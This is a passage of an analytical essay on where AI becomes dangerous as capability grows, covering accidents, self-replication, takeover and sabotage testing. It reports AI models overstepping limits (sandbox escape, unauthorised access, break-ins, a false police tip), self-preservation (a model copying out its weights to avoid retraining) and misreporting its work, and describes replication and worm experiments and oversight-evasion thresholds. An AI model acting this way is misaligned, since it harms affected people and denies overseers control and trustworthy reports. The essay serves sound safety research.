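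Most of the increase comes from how people use the AI. If they gave system D only A's work and kept A's checks, the expected loss would be 50 cents a year. Accident risk may fall steadily as capability c rises if the setting E stays the same, but in the table E changes as c rises.

This can happen even when people are careful. Checking each task for one minute would take about 17 hours a year for system A. For system D it would take 83 full-time workers, whose pay would use up some of the savings that made the AI attractive.

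The example proves only that gaps are possible. With other invented numbers, the risk would only rise or only fall. But Anthropic has described a real model that was both better behaved and more dangerous than the ones before it.

### The best-behaved model with the greatest risk

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a detailed report on a model and its tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. The company said that on essentially every dimension it could measure, the model was by a significant margin the best-aligned it had released, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what the company wanted. Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

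Anthropic explained this by comparing it to mountaineering guides. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because clients hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote and dangerous places.

The company gave three reasons why greater capability raises the risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it misunderstands a request or acts on a bad intention. It often completes tasks in ways the average user finds less intuitive, so casual oversight works less well. And people can get more out of it by letting it work alone with wider permissions, which gives them a reason to watch it less closely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reduces these reasons to one, that more capable models can do more harm if they fail, and leaves out oversight.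 But if people catch fewer errors, the expected harm rises even if each error does no more damage than before.

Much as the analogy suggests, Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview unusually reliable, used it widely, and often gave it more permissions and less supervision than earlier models. The company then recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to stop one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version publicly posted internal technical material against the user's wishes.

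In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic is fairly confident that in such cases the model was trying to complete its task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal.

The company also estimated how often several kinds of unwanted behaviour occurred. A "completion" is one output from the model, and an "episode" is one attempt at a training task.

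| Behaviour | Where Anthropic looked | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction to reach the user's goal | Internal use | Less than 0.01% of completions |
| Clear dishonesty | Internal use | Less than 0.0002% of completions |
| Putting confidential data on pages that outsiders could reach | Internal use | Less than 0.0002% of completions |
| Gaining more access than the environment allowed | Training | About 0.2% of episodes |
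| Trying to get past network restrictions | Training | About 0.05% of episodes, with success in about 0.01% |
| Destructive action under time pressure, with no human to ask | Simulated test | 0.3% of the time |

The figures for internal use cover early versions as well as the final one, and Anthropic found no clear case of the dishonest behaviour in the final version. The last figure is for the final version only. A rate of 0.01% means up to 100 attempts per million completions, though most of those attempts may do no harm. The bypass attempts that Anthropic detected in internal use were never subtle and often failed.

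These rates are not enough to measure the danger. On every test that isolated the model's tendencies and decisions, all the versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used appeared less risky than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Such tests measure something like the error rate, but not how many tasks people will give the model, how closely they will check its work, or what it will have access to.

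Anthropic says it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them internally. It ran 24 hours of alignment tests before letting the model work as an agent on its systems, but these tests missed the most concerning behaviour. That behaviour emerged in long sessions on networked computers, which the automated tests could not imitate well.

In the risk update, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company considers serious harm very unlikely if people closely review an AI's work and the AI cannot reliably carry out complex technical tasks. It considers the risk higher if the AI routinely does the work of a senior technical employee with very little oversight. The rating is good evidence that accident risk can rise while a model's behaviour improves, but it is based on the company's judgement and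 not on a measured loss. It also covers only one step from one model to the next, which is too little to show a gap.

### Safer models can follow riskier ones

Later models provide some evidence that risk can rise and then fall. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic then recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. In one simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

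Mythos 5 also seemed unusually bad, compared with the other models, on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning about evidence. The improvement in the newer models may be smaller in real life than in the simulation. They took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated.

A gap could also appear if a developer withheld one model because it failed alignment tests, then trained a more capable model that passed them. This gap would come from differences in how the models tend to behave, which depend on their training, whereas the gap in the invented example came from how people used the AI. A developer could not find either gap by ranking the models on capability.

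### A false tip to the police

Models less capable than the leading ones can also cause accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests.

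One case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. On July 18, it was doing an automated exercise that required it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description of the killer.

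Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's account, that the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Similarly, the cleaning robot knocks over the vase because nobody thought to mention it.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam filter had prevented any harm to the investigation before anyone at Anthropic or the police knew of the problem.

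Fortune also quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the reported behaviours were forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This lowers the accident risk of every model tested without changing the models, but it also makes the tests less like real use.

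How often a model oversteps can depend heavily on the situation. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The rate of bypass attempts in Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview was thousands of times lower. The ratio means little by itself, because the two figures concern different models and count different things, but someone who had seen only the lower figure would have been badly prepared for this exercise.

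### Random mistakes and repeated ones

Accidents also depend on whether an AI's mistakes follow a pattern. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a paper from early 2026, *The Hot Mess of AI*, that asks how AI systems fail. They might systematically pursue goals that people did not intend, or they might be a "hot mess" and take nonsensical actions that serve no goal. In the paper, Alexander Hägele and colleagues ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided their errors into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

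incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Incoherence ranges from 0, for a model that makes the same mistake every time, to 1, for a model whose mistakes vary but cancel out on average. Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

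This would be fairly good news for some kinds of accident, because random mistakes are easier to contain. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail each day, and the company can plan for that. It can also run the same task twice and compare the answers. If the copies all share one flaw, nothing may go wrong for months, and then all 1,000 fail on the same day. Both cases average ten failures a day, so the average cannot distinguish them. Comparing answers would not catch a shared flaw, because the copies would all give the same wrong answer.

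The break-ins during cybersecurity tests do not quite fit either description. Anthropic found that the models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run and kept trying to solve the exercise, which is too organised for a hot mess, but it found no sign of any goal beyond the exercise. So an accident can involve long, competent planning for an ordinary task, and a more capable model can carry such a plan further.

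### Do accidents stay small?

Someone who wants to use AI inside the useful-but-safe range could reply that accidents should not limit the range. People accept accidents from cars and medicines, repair what they can and learn from what went wrong, whereas they might never recover from a takeover. This reply has some merit. The false tip went to a spam folder. After changing how it trained Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw no severe incidents with the final version. If the range ended at the first accident, it would have ended years ago, with models far too weak to help with alignment research.

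But people can correct only the accidents they notice. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which the model had internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this serious. These cases were also comparatively easy to detect, because the models never tried to hide the evidence.

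A run of small accidents does not guarantee that the next one will be small. The same mistaken command might delete a folder of test files on one computer and a hospital's patient records on another. Anthropic wrote that the break-ins had changed its view of how severe the consequences of these already known failures could be. When it gave outside organisations access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic urged them not to deploy it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

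That advice restricts where people use a model, which suits the risk of accidents better than a fixed limit on capability does. A model might be acceptable for writing code that a person reviews but unacceptable for running a power grid without supervision. The risk of accidents would then rule out some uses of an AI, but there would still be a useful but safe range of capability for work that people can check and undo.

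Alignment research, the work that many people most want from such an AI, may be hard to check. In tests before internal use, Anthropic found that an early version of Mythos Preview tended to misrepresent its work. It claimed to have completed steps that it hadn't, and it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs in difficult mathematics. These failures were detectable, but the model's competence made them harder to spot. A similar failure in alignment research might cause no immediate harm. It could persuade people that a stronger system was safe to build, and the damage would come only after they had built it.

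A computer can verify a formal proof, and a faulty program often fails when someone runs it. Nobody has an equally reliable test for an argument that a future model will behave well, so human experts have to work through it themselves. How fast they can do this may limit how much AI labour a developer can safely use for alignment research, even if the AI could produce far more.

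## Where is the edge if danger means surviving and spreading without human control?

People can usually end an accident by switching the AI off. Some researchers would therefore end the safe range at the point where this stops working because the AI can keep itself running and make copies faster than anyone can find them. ARC Evals, which later became METR, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for this ability in 2023.

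Surviving and spreading without human control has four parts. The AI has to obtain computing power, by earning money to rent machines or by breaking into someone else's. It has to run a copy of itself there, which requires the model weights, the software that runs them and the program through which the model acts. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as roughly this step, done without human supervision. The copies then have to survive crashes, unpaid bills and attempts to remove them. They also have to adapt, because unfamiliar hardware or a new defence will eventually break any fixed plan.

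Computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine for decades, but a worm's author has to foresee the kinds of device it will meet. An AI might work out how to spread to an unfamiliar device by itself. It would need much the same abilities whether a person released it on purpose, which would be misuse, or it started spreading on its own initiative.

### Early tests and a disputed claim

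Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals tested early versions and found them ineffective at replicating. Later that year, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Megan Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals gave four simple AI agents twelve tasks of the kind a self-sustaining AI would face. The agents completed only the easiest.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a much more alarming result in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested two models that anyone could download. Meta's model started a separate working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's did so in 90%.

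The dispute is over what this showed. The models started with their own weights, a computer able to run them, and an instruction to replicate. The Fudan researchers thought the result was significant because the models planned the steps and solved problems themselves. But the test covered only one of the four parts, getting a copy running, which a competent programmer could automate with a short script. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, make a similar point about the group's follow-up study, in which a smaller model succeeded 70% of the time but also had access to the target machine from the start.

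The UK AI Security Institute tried to test the whole ability to survive and spread with RepliBench (2025), a set of 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a developer's systems, deploying them on new machines, and persisting there. The best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, where the score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model can reach 50% by succeeding in only about 7% of them. The institute scored the tasks separately, so a model never had to do them in sequence. Models did poorly at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

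*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it examined conflict. The review came out in October 2026 but covers systems only up to mid-2025, and the experiments of 2026 have made it outdated.

### What models could do by late 2026

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined breaking in and copying in one test. An AI agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a complete model onto it and start the model there. The table shows the share of runs that ended with a working copy.

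| Model | Released | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not stated | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed an Alibaba model instead. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model that anyone can download, did copy itself. It needs one data-centre chip, which rents for one or two dollars an hour. In a separate run, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. A person gave one instruction at the start, and nobody intervened after that.

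In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested spread across a larger network. Their worm ran downloadable models on the machines it had taken over, so its author paid nothing for each new infection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in fifteen seven-day experiments, the worm reached an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines on an isolated network, and some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm also exploited three software flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, so the model could not have learned about them in training. This is better evidence of adaptation than anything in the earlier tests.

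The newest result is from Anthropic. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) ran a model of 26 billion parameters split across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. In another test, an AI had to spread across eight simulated devices and set up a working model on each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, a larger downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed single steps but not the whole sequence. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, the smaller models' success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

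Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the software project Rocky Linux, said on X that Anthropic had engineered the experiment to succeed. He is right about the set-up, in which the researchers' own software launched the AI, its instructions were to spread, and the target devices required no password. Anthropic's researchers concede much of this. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" and notes that they treat the results as an upper bound.

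All three experiments used targets that were easy to enter. The targets in Air and colleagues' experiment lacked defences such as firewalls, limits on repeated requests and software that detects intruders. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. In real life, the agent would have to find servers that are reachable, poorly protected and powerful enough to run the model, which they think is probably the main obstacle.

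Renting machines would avoid the search but requires money and, often, proof of identity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in February that models could not reliably pass cloud companies' identity checks. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that AI agents could soon pay for their own operation, and cites users who already have agents trading and doing freelance work. In those cases, a person owns the account and can close it.

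### When does a population of copies grow?

A single successful copy doesn't make an AI hard to remove. Suppose each copy makes k attempts to spread before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The average number of successors per copy is then

G = k × p.

The population grows like an epidemic if G stays above 1 and dies out if G stays below 1, even if some copies succeed along the way.

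At the 33% success rate that Qwen3.6-27B achieved, four attempts per copy are enough for the number of copies to grow. Another Qwen model succeeded in only 6% of runs when each copy had to launch the next by itself, and at that rate each copy needs 17 attempts. One replication took 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade experiments, so 17 attempts would take less than a day. Companies take a median of 10 days to notice an intruder, according to Air and colleagues.

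Real machines would lower p, though nobody knows by how much. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, a copy would need more than 1,000 attempts, which would take three to six weeks at the same pace, and the median company would have found it by then. The upper edge for uncontrolled survival is therefore roughly the capability at which G passes 1. That edge depends on the security of other people's computers as well as on the model, so the same model might die out among well-run servers and multiply among neglected television boxes. No published test has measured G outside a laboratory.

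G also assumes that the AI tries to spread. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models can attempt it in special circumstances, however. In one experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, it copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In another, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running. These findings matter less if a person releases the AI, because that person can instruct it to spread.

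### The case for drawing the line here

Most plans for using powerful AI safely assume that people can correct mistakes. A developer who finds that a model behaves badly can retrain, restrict or withdraw it, as long as the model runs on the developer's computers. Once copies are spreading elsewhere, people have to find and shut off all of them, and any copy they miss may start spreading again.

METR examined how this might happen in a 2024 analysis of "rogue replication". Longterm Wiki summarises the scenario, in which AI agents acquire resources, evade shutdown and might grow to a population able to do the work of millions of people. Another summary, PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, reports METR's conclusion that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents.

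Prominent scientists have asked governments to treat replication as a red line. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists and public figures launched in September 2025, also gave self-replication as an example of something an international agreement could ban.

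People disagree about the Fudan result partly because of how the Beijing statement is worded. If the words "able to" are decisive, a model that can start its own copy has crossed the line, and the Fudan group's title was fair. If the line is meant to stop AI from spreading against people's wishes, the experiment was far from crossing it, because the researchers had told their models to replicate and had supplied the computer.

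Replication is also a more practical limit than an AI taking over the world, which nobody can test. Researchers have now tested replication several times on isolated networks.

The argument about the off switch is weaker for models that anyone can download, because thousands of people may hold copies and no company can recall them. Self-replication would still matter, because today each copy runs only while a person chooses to run it. For models that stay on a developer's servers, the ability to escape and keep running would be a much larger change.

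### Spreading without much power

An AI that survives may still be unable to do much. Zhou and Freeman's television boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a page of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers considered a worm that had taken over two million such devices, about as many as a real network of hijacked devices once had. The worm could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once, but the devices' combined computing power would equal only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. At the prices Air and colleagues give, anyone can rent that much for $100 to $160 an hour.

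The most capable models are also the hardest to spread because they are so large. Nolan reports that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, that many parameters would fill 2.5 terabytes, and holding them in memory would take 32 H100 chips. A model that fits on a neglected device is far weaker. Uncontrolled survival therefore does not fit well on a single scale of capability, because a small model could be past the edge while a much stronger one is not. The large model might install a smaller one, as Claude and GPT did in the Palisade tests, but then the smaller model is the one that survives.

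This limit may not last. Small models are improving quickly, and a network of hijacked devices can do damage that depends little on the model's intelligence, such as overwhelming a hospital's systems with traffic. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. If it doubled every three days and nobody interfered, one infected device would become a million in two months. Defenders would have time to respond, but they would have to clean or block the devices one by one because there would be no central point to shut off.

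### Doing harm without spreading

An AI that never leaves its developer's computers can be more dangerous than one that does. It may already have permission to write the company's code, run experiments and use large amounts of computing power, so it doesn't need to earn money, pass identity checks or break into anything. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that such agents might sabotage safety work or set up an unauthorised deployment on the developer's own servers. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists sabotage, which doesn't require the AI to copy itself, first among the company's threat models for autonomous AI.

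METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of this danger, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated. It studies "rogue deployment", meaning AI agents that run inside a company without its authorisation. In his discussion of the report, the podcast host Robert Wiblin suggests a mundane motive for rogue deployment. Developers reward models for solving a problem by whatever means they can find, and extra computing power often helps. He adds that the models were still too poor at some key steps to do meaningful damage.

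*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four things that news reports tend to confuse: breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of a restricted environment, escaping completely, and infiltrating an organisation from the inside. AI agents have already done the first two, and Sourbut's running example is the 2026 "swarm attack" on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Full escape and infiltration remain hypothetical. An agent that has broken out of a test may still be running on its developer's machines, where the developer can stop it after finding out. A model can therefore break in or break out without reaching a replication threshold.

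According to PulseAugur, METR gave low priority to a threshold for rogue replication, despite finding that shutdown would probably be impractical. It concentrated instead on testing adaptation and general autonomy. This makes sense if replication is mainly a way of using other abilities. An agent that can run a profitable fraud or attack a power company is dangerous even as a single copy, while many copies of an agent that can do neither are mostly a nuisance. Copying makes a harmful agent harder to stop, so models' progress towards replication still matters. But a developer who treats replication as the only danger will restrict some fairly harmless models and overlook some harmful ones.

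### How companies moved away from the line

Early frontier safety frameworks treated replication as a serious limit. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had a domain for autonomy. A model reached its threshold when it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain additional copies on hardware it rented. Google DeepMind classed this as a misuse risk, arguing that bad actors could scale up such a model's activity and that others would struggle to constrain it. The company listed protection against AI that acts against humans as future work.

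Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, has no autonomy domain. Google now has a lower-level threshold for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. A model could do this without ever copying itself. The framework now mentions escape in only one sentence, which says that measures against theft of the weights also protect against a model that tries to copy itself out.

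Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards for a model capable of autonomous replication. According to Air and colleagues, the second version, in 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and the third, in 2026, dropped it from that set of thresholds. The table of thresholds in the current version does not include replication.

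In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, so replication no longer affects whether the company may release a model. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for tracking a risk: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that replication did not yet meet all five, but did not say which ones it failed. After the experiments of 2026, it would be hard to argue that replication is implausible or unmeasurable. Its severity is more doubtful, for the reasons that led METR to shift its focus away from replication, but a population of copies that nobody can remove would clearly be a harm that is impossible to remedy.

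Part of the old line remains in OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has three tiers for loss of control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can avoid oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex tasks reliably, but below the level of human experts | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
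| 2 | Match a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades many methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects and work alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

OpenAI has no separate tier for replication. The closest match is an example under Tier 3, a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold required only that a model rent hardware and keep copies running, and did not mention countermeasures. Under OpenAI's tiers, a small model that spread through unprotected television boxes could still be in Tier 1, because it would be far below expert level at everything else.

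## Where is the edge if danger means being able to take over?

Takeover capability means having a real chance of disempowering humanity despite the defences in place, which is a much higher bar than being hard to remove. A small model that spreads through neglected television boxes might be almost impossible to remove and still have no way of taking power from people. Whether an AI would use takeover capability is a separate question from whether it has it. The generals of most countries could attempt a coup with some chance of success and never do, but a country still has to consider the risk that they might, which it doesn't have to do for its postal workers.

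### Routes, odds and accomplices

Takeover capability comes in degrees. According to Carlsmith, people are more vulnerable when AIs have more routes to power, when those routes are more likely to work, and when fewer AIs have to act together.

An AI's scruples protect people less when there are more ways for it to take over. Suppose an AI would never kill anyone but has no objection to fraud. If it could take over only by causing a deadly pandemic, people would be safe from it, but they would not be safe if it could also take over using only money and deception.

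Better odds can tempt a less ambitious AI. Suppose an AI values carrying on as it is at V₀, a successful takeover at V₁ and a failed attempt at V_f. If it simply weighs outcomes by their probability, an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above

p* = (V₀ − V_f) / (V₁ − V_f).

If a failed takeover attempt is worth 0 to an AI and a successful one is worth 100, an AI that is fairly content with its present situation, with V₀ at 90, would make an attempt only if its chance of success were above 90%. An AI with V₀ at 5 would try at any chance above 5%. Real models may not reason like this, but the formula shows why the same chance of success can be harmless with one AI and dangerous with another.

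The number of AIs that must cooperate matters less if they are alike. If a takeover requires ten separately developed AIs, and each has an independent 10% chance of joining, the chance that all ten join is one in ten billion. But developers run many copies of each model, and those copies probably share the same motives, so the chance that ten copies all join could be close to 10%.

Carlsmith thinks that people who argue about AI risk focus too often on the extreme case, in which AIs could take over very easily and in many ways. An AI that has only one difficult way to take over, with a 2% chance of success, is a different problem, even though a strict reading of "non-trivial" would put both cases past the upper edge of the useful but safe range.

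### Where safety depends on motives

The chance that an AI takes over is

P(takeover) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

Below the upper edge, P(success | attempt) is close to zero. In the spicy zone beyond it, people depend on P(attempt) staying low.

Carlsmith expects that anyone who builds superintelligent agents will eventually have to rely on their motives to some extent, partly because limiting the options of an AI with superhuman strategies requires superhuman oversight. He also points out that nobody has to build such agents. Useful work can continue in the spicy zone if people have learned enough about shaping an AI's motives. Below the upper edge, a developer can show that a model is unable to do something, but beyond it the developer has to show that the model is unwilling, even though a loyal model may behave exactly like one that is waiting for better odds.

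A model's behaviour could also change while its motives stay the same. The contented AI in the example would behave perfectly if a takeover had an 85% chance of success, but would attempt one if the chance were 95%. A long record of good behaviour at lower odds would not reveal this.

### The case that there is no range at all

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, doubt that AI can ever be both capable enough to solve alignment and too weak to take over. They argue that an AI that could solve alignment would probably have to outdo the best human experts in AI research and weigh evidence better than groups of those experts do. It would also think much faster than people and run in many copies. These abilities alone might be enough for a takeover.

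Such an AI would probably also notice if its goals differed from the ones people meant to give it. Human instructions conflict and leave gaps, so the AI would need to be good at reconciling competing aims, and it could apply that skill to its own aims. Its work would be to think about what drives AI systems for the equivalent of years. MIRI's researchers expect that its goals would differ, because developers know how to train a model to be competent but cannot reliably give it particular goals. Even if a suitable range of capability exists, they think it is narrow and that competing companies would race past it.

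There might be no level of capability that is both useful and safe. Carlsmith notes that AI might become able to disempower humanity before it can radically improve safety work. He also says that MIRI's leaders had concluded by early 2024 that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They thought people should first enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading minds to computers, and then let the smarter people solve the problem. This would take a long time, so it would probably require a sustained global pause in AI development.

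### What partial help could do

Defenders of using AI for safety research can accept much of this argument. If people hand all safety research to an AI and act on its conclusions, they let it design its successors and vouch for their safety. Such an AI could take over almost by definition, so full automation of alignment research belongs in the spicy zone. The question is how much an AI can contribute before it reaches that zone.

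An AI that knows it has bad motives can still be useful. A developer could assume that the model is hostile, restrict what it can do, check what it produces, and use a large amount of its labour on the narrower problem of aligning an AI just capable enough to take over the research. The new AI would have to pursue the aims its developers intended, even on tasks they can't easily check, and not scheme against them, but it wouldn't need a perfect grasp of human values. It could then work on aligning its own successor.

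Carlsmith adds that progress can come from many smaller improvements, such as better software security, rather than from one decisive act by one very powerful AI. Systems that do not act as agents could make some of these improvements.

The MIRI researchers answer that partial progress on alignment does little to make greater capability safe. They think that anyone who could reliably give a weak AI the right goals would need to understand minds so deeply that they would already have solved most of the problem. Nobody knows whether alignment depends mostly on a few deep insights or consists mostly of problems that people can divide up and check. An AI's help could be very useful in the second case, but in the first it may leave the hardest part unsolved even if it helps with everything else.

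The argument that no range of capability is both useful and safe is strong if the AI has to do all the work. It is weaker if the AI only has to help, because an AI intelligent enough to help may still lack the power to take over. It might know how to take over but be unable to do so from a closely monitored computer. But restrictions on the AI also limit how much it can help, so the range may be narrower than a list of useful tasks suggests. Even if the range exists, Carlsmith notes that people could fail to benefit from it, either because they can't tell good safety work from bad or because the AI deliberately does safety work badly while doing other work well.

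### Why developers test for sabotage

Nobody can directly test whether an AI is able to take over the world, so developers look for the ability to sabotage the organisation that uses the AI, which should appear earlier. An AI inside an AI company could make a later catastrophe more likely by tampering with safety research or with the training of the next model, without having to defeat anyone.

Sabotage is much easier to study than takeover. An evaluator can give a model an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one, then count how often it completes both before a monitor notices. These tests provide some evidence about both factors in the takeover formula. Evaluators can test a model's ability by instructing it to attempt sabotage, and its propensity by giving it an opportunity and seeing whether it tries.

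Anthropic began assessing this risk formally in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the assessment as practice for future obligations under the company's own policy. They rated the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 attributed the danger to heavy use by powerful organisations such as AI developers and governments. That report covered innocent mistakes in high-stakes positions as well as deliberate sabotage, but Anthropic's later assessments leave innocent mistakes out.

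That exclusion could be a serious gap. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic concentrates on intentional harm even though recent failures at OpenAI did mostly incidental damage, including to its model training. Corrupted training can make later models more dangerous whether or not an AI meant to corrupt it.

### Ability, reliance and access

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". An AI reaches it under these conditions:

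- People rely on it heavily.
- It has extensive access to sensitive assets.
- It has a moderate capacity to pursue goals by itself and to act by subterfuge.
- Together, these make it plausible that the AI could, if something directed it to that end, carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

Only the capacity for independent action and subterfuge is a property of the model. Suppose two companies use identical copies of a model. One uses it to draft letters, and the other lets it write the training code for its successor and review the evidence that the successor is safe. Only the second company's copy could be past the threshold, and it could have crossed the threshold without any new training, just because staff gave it more work. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies and perhaps later in governments.

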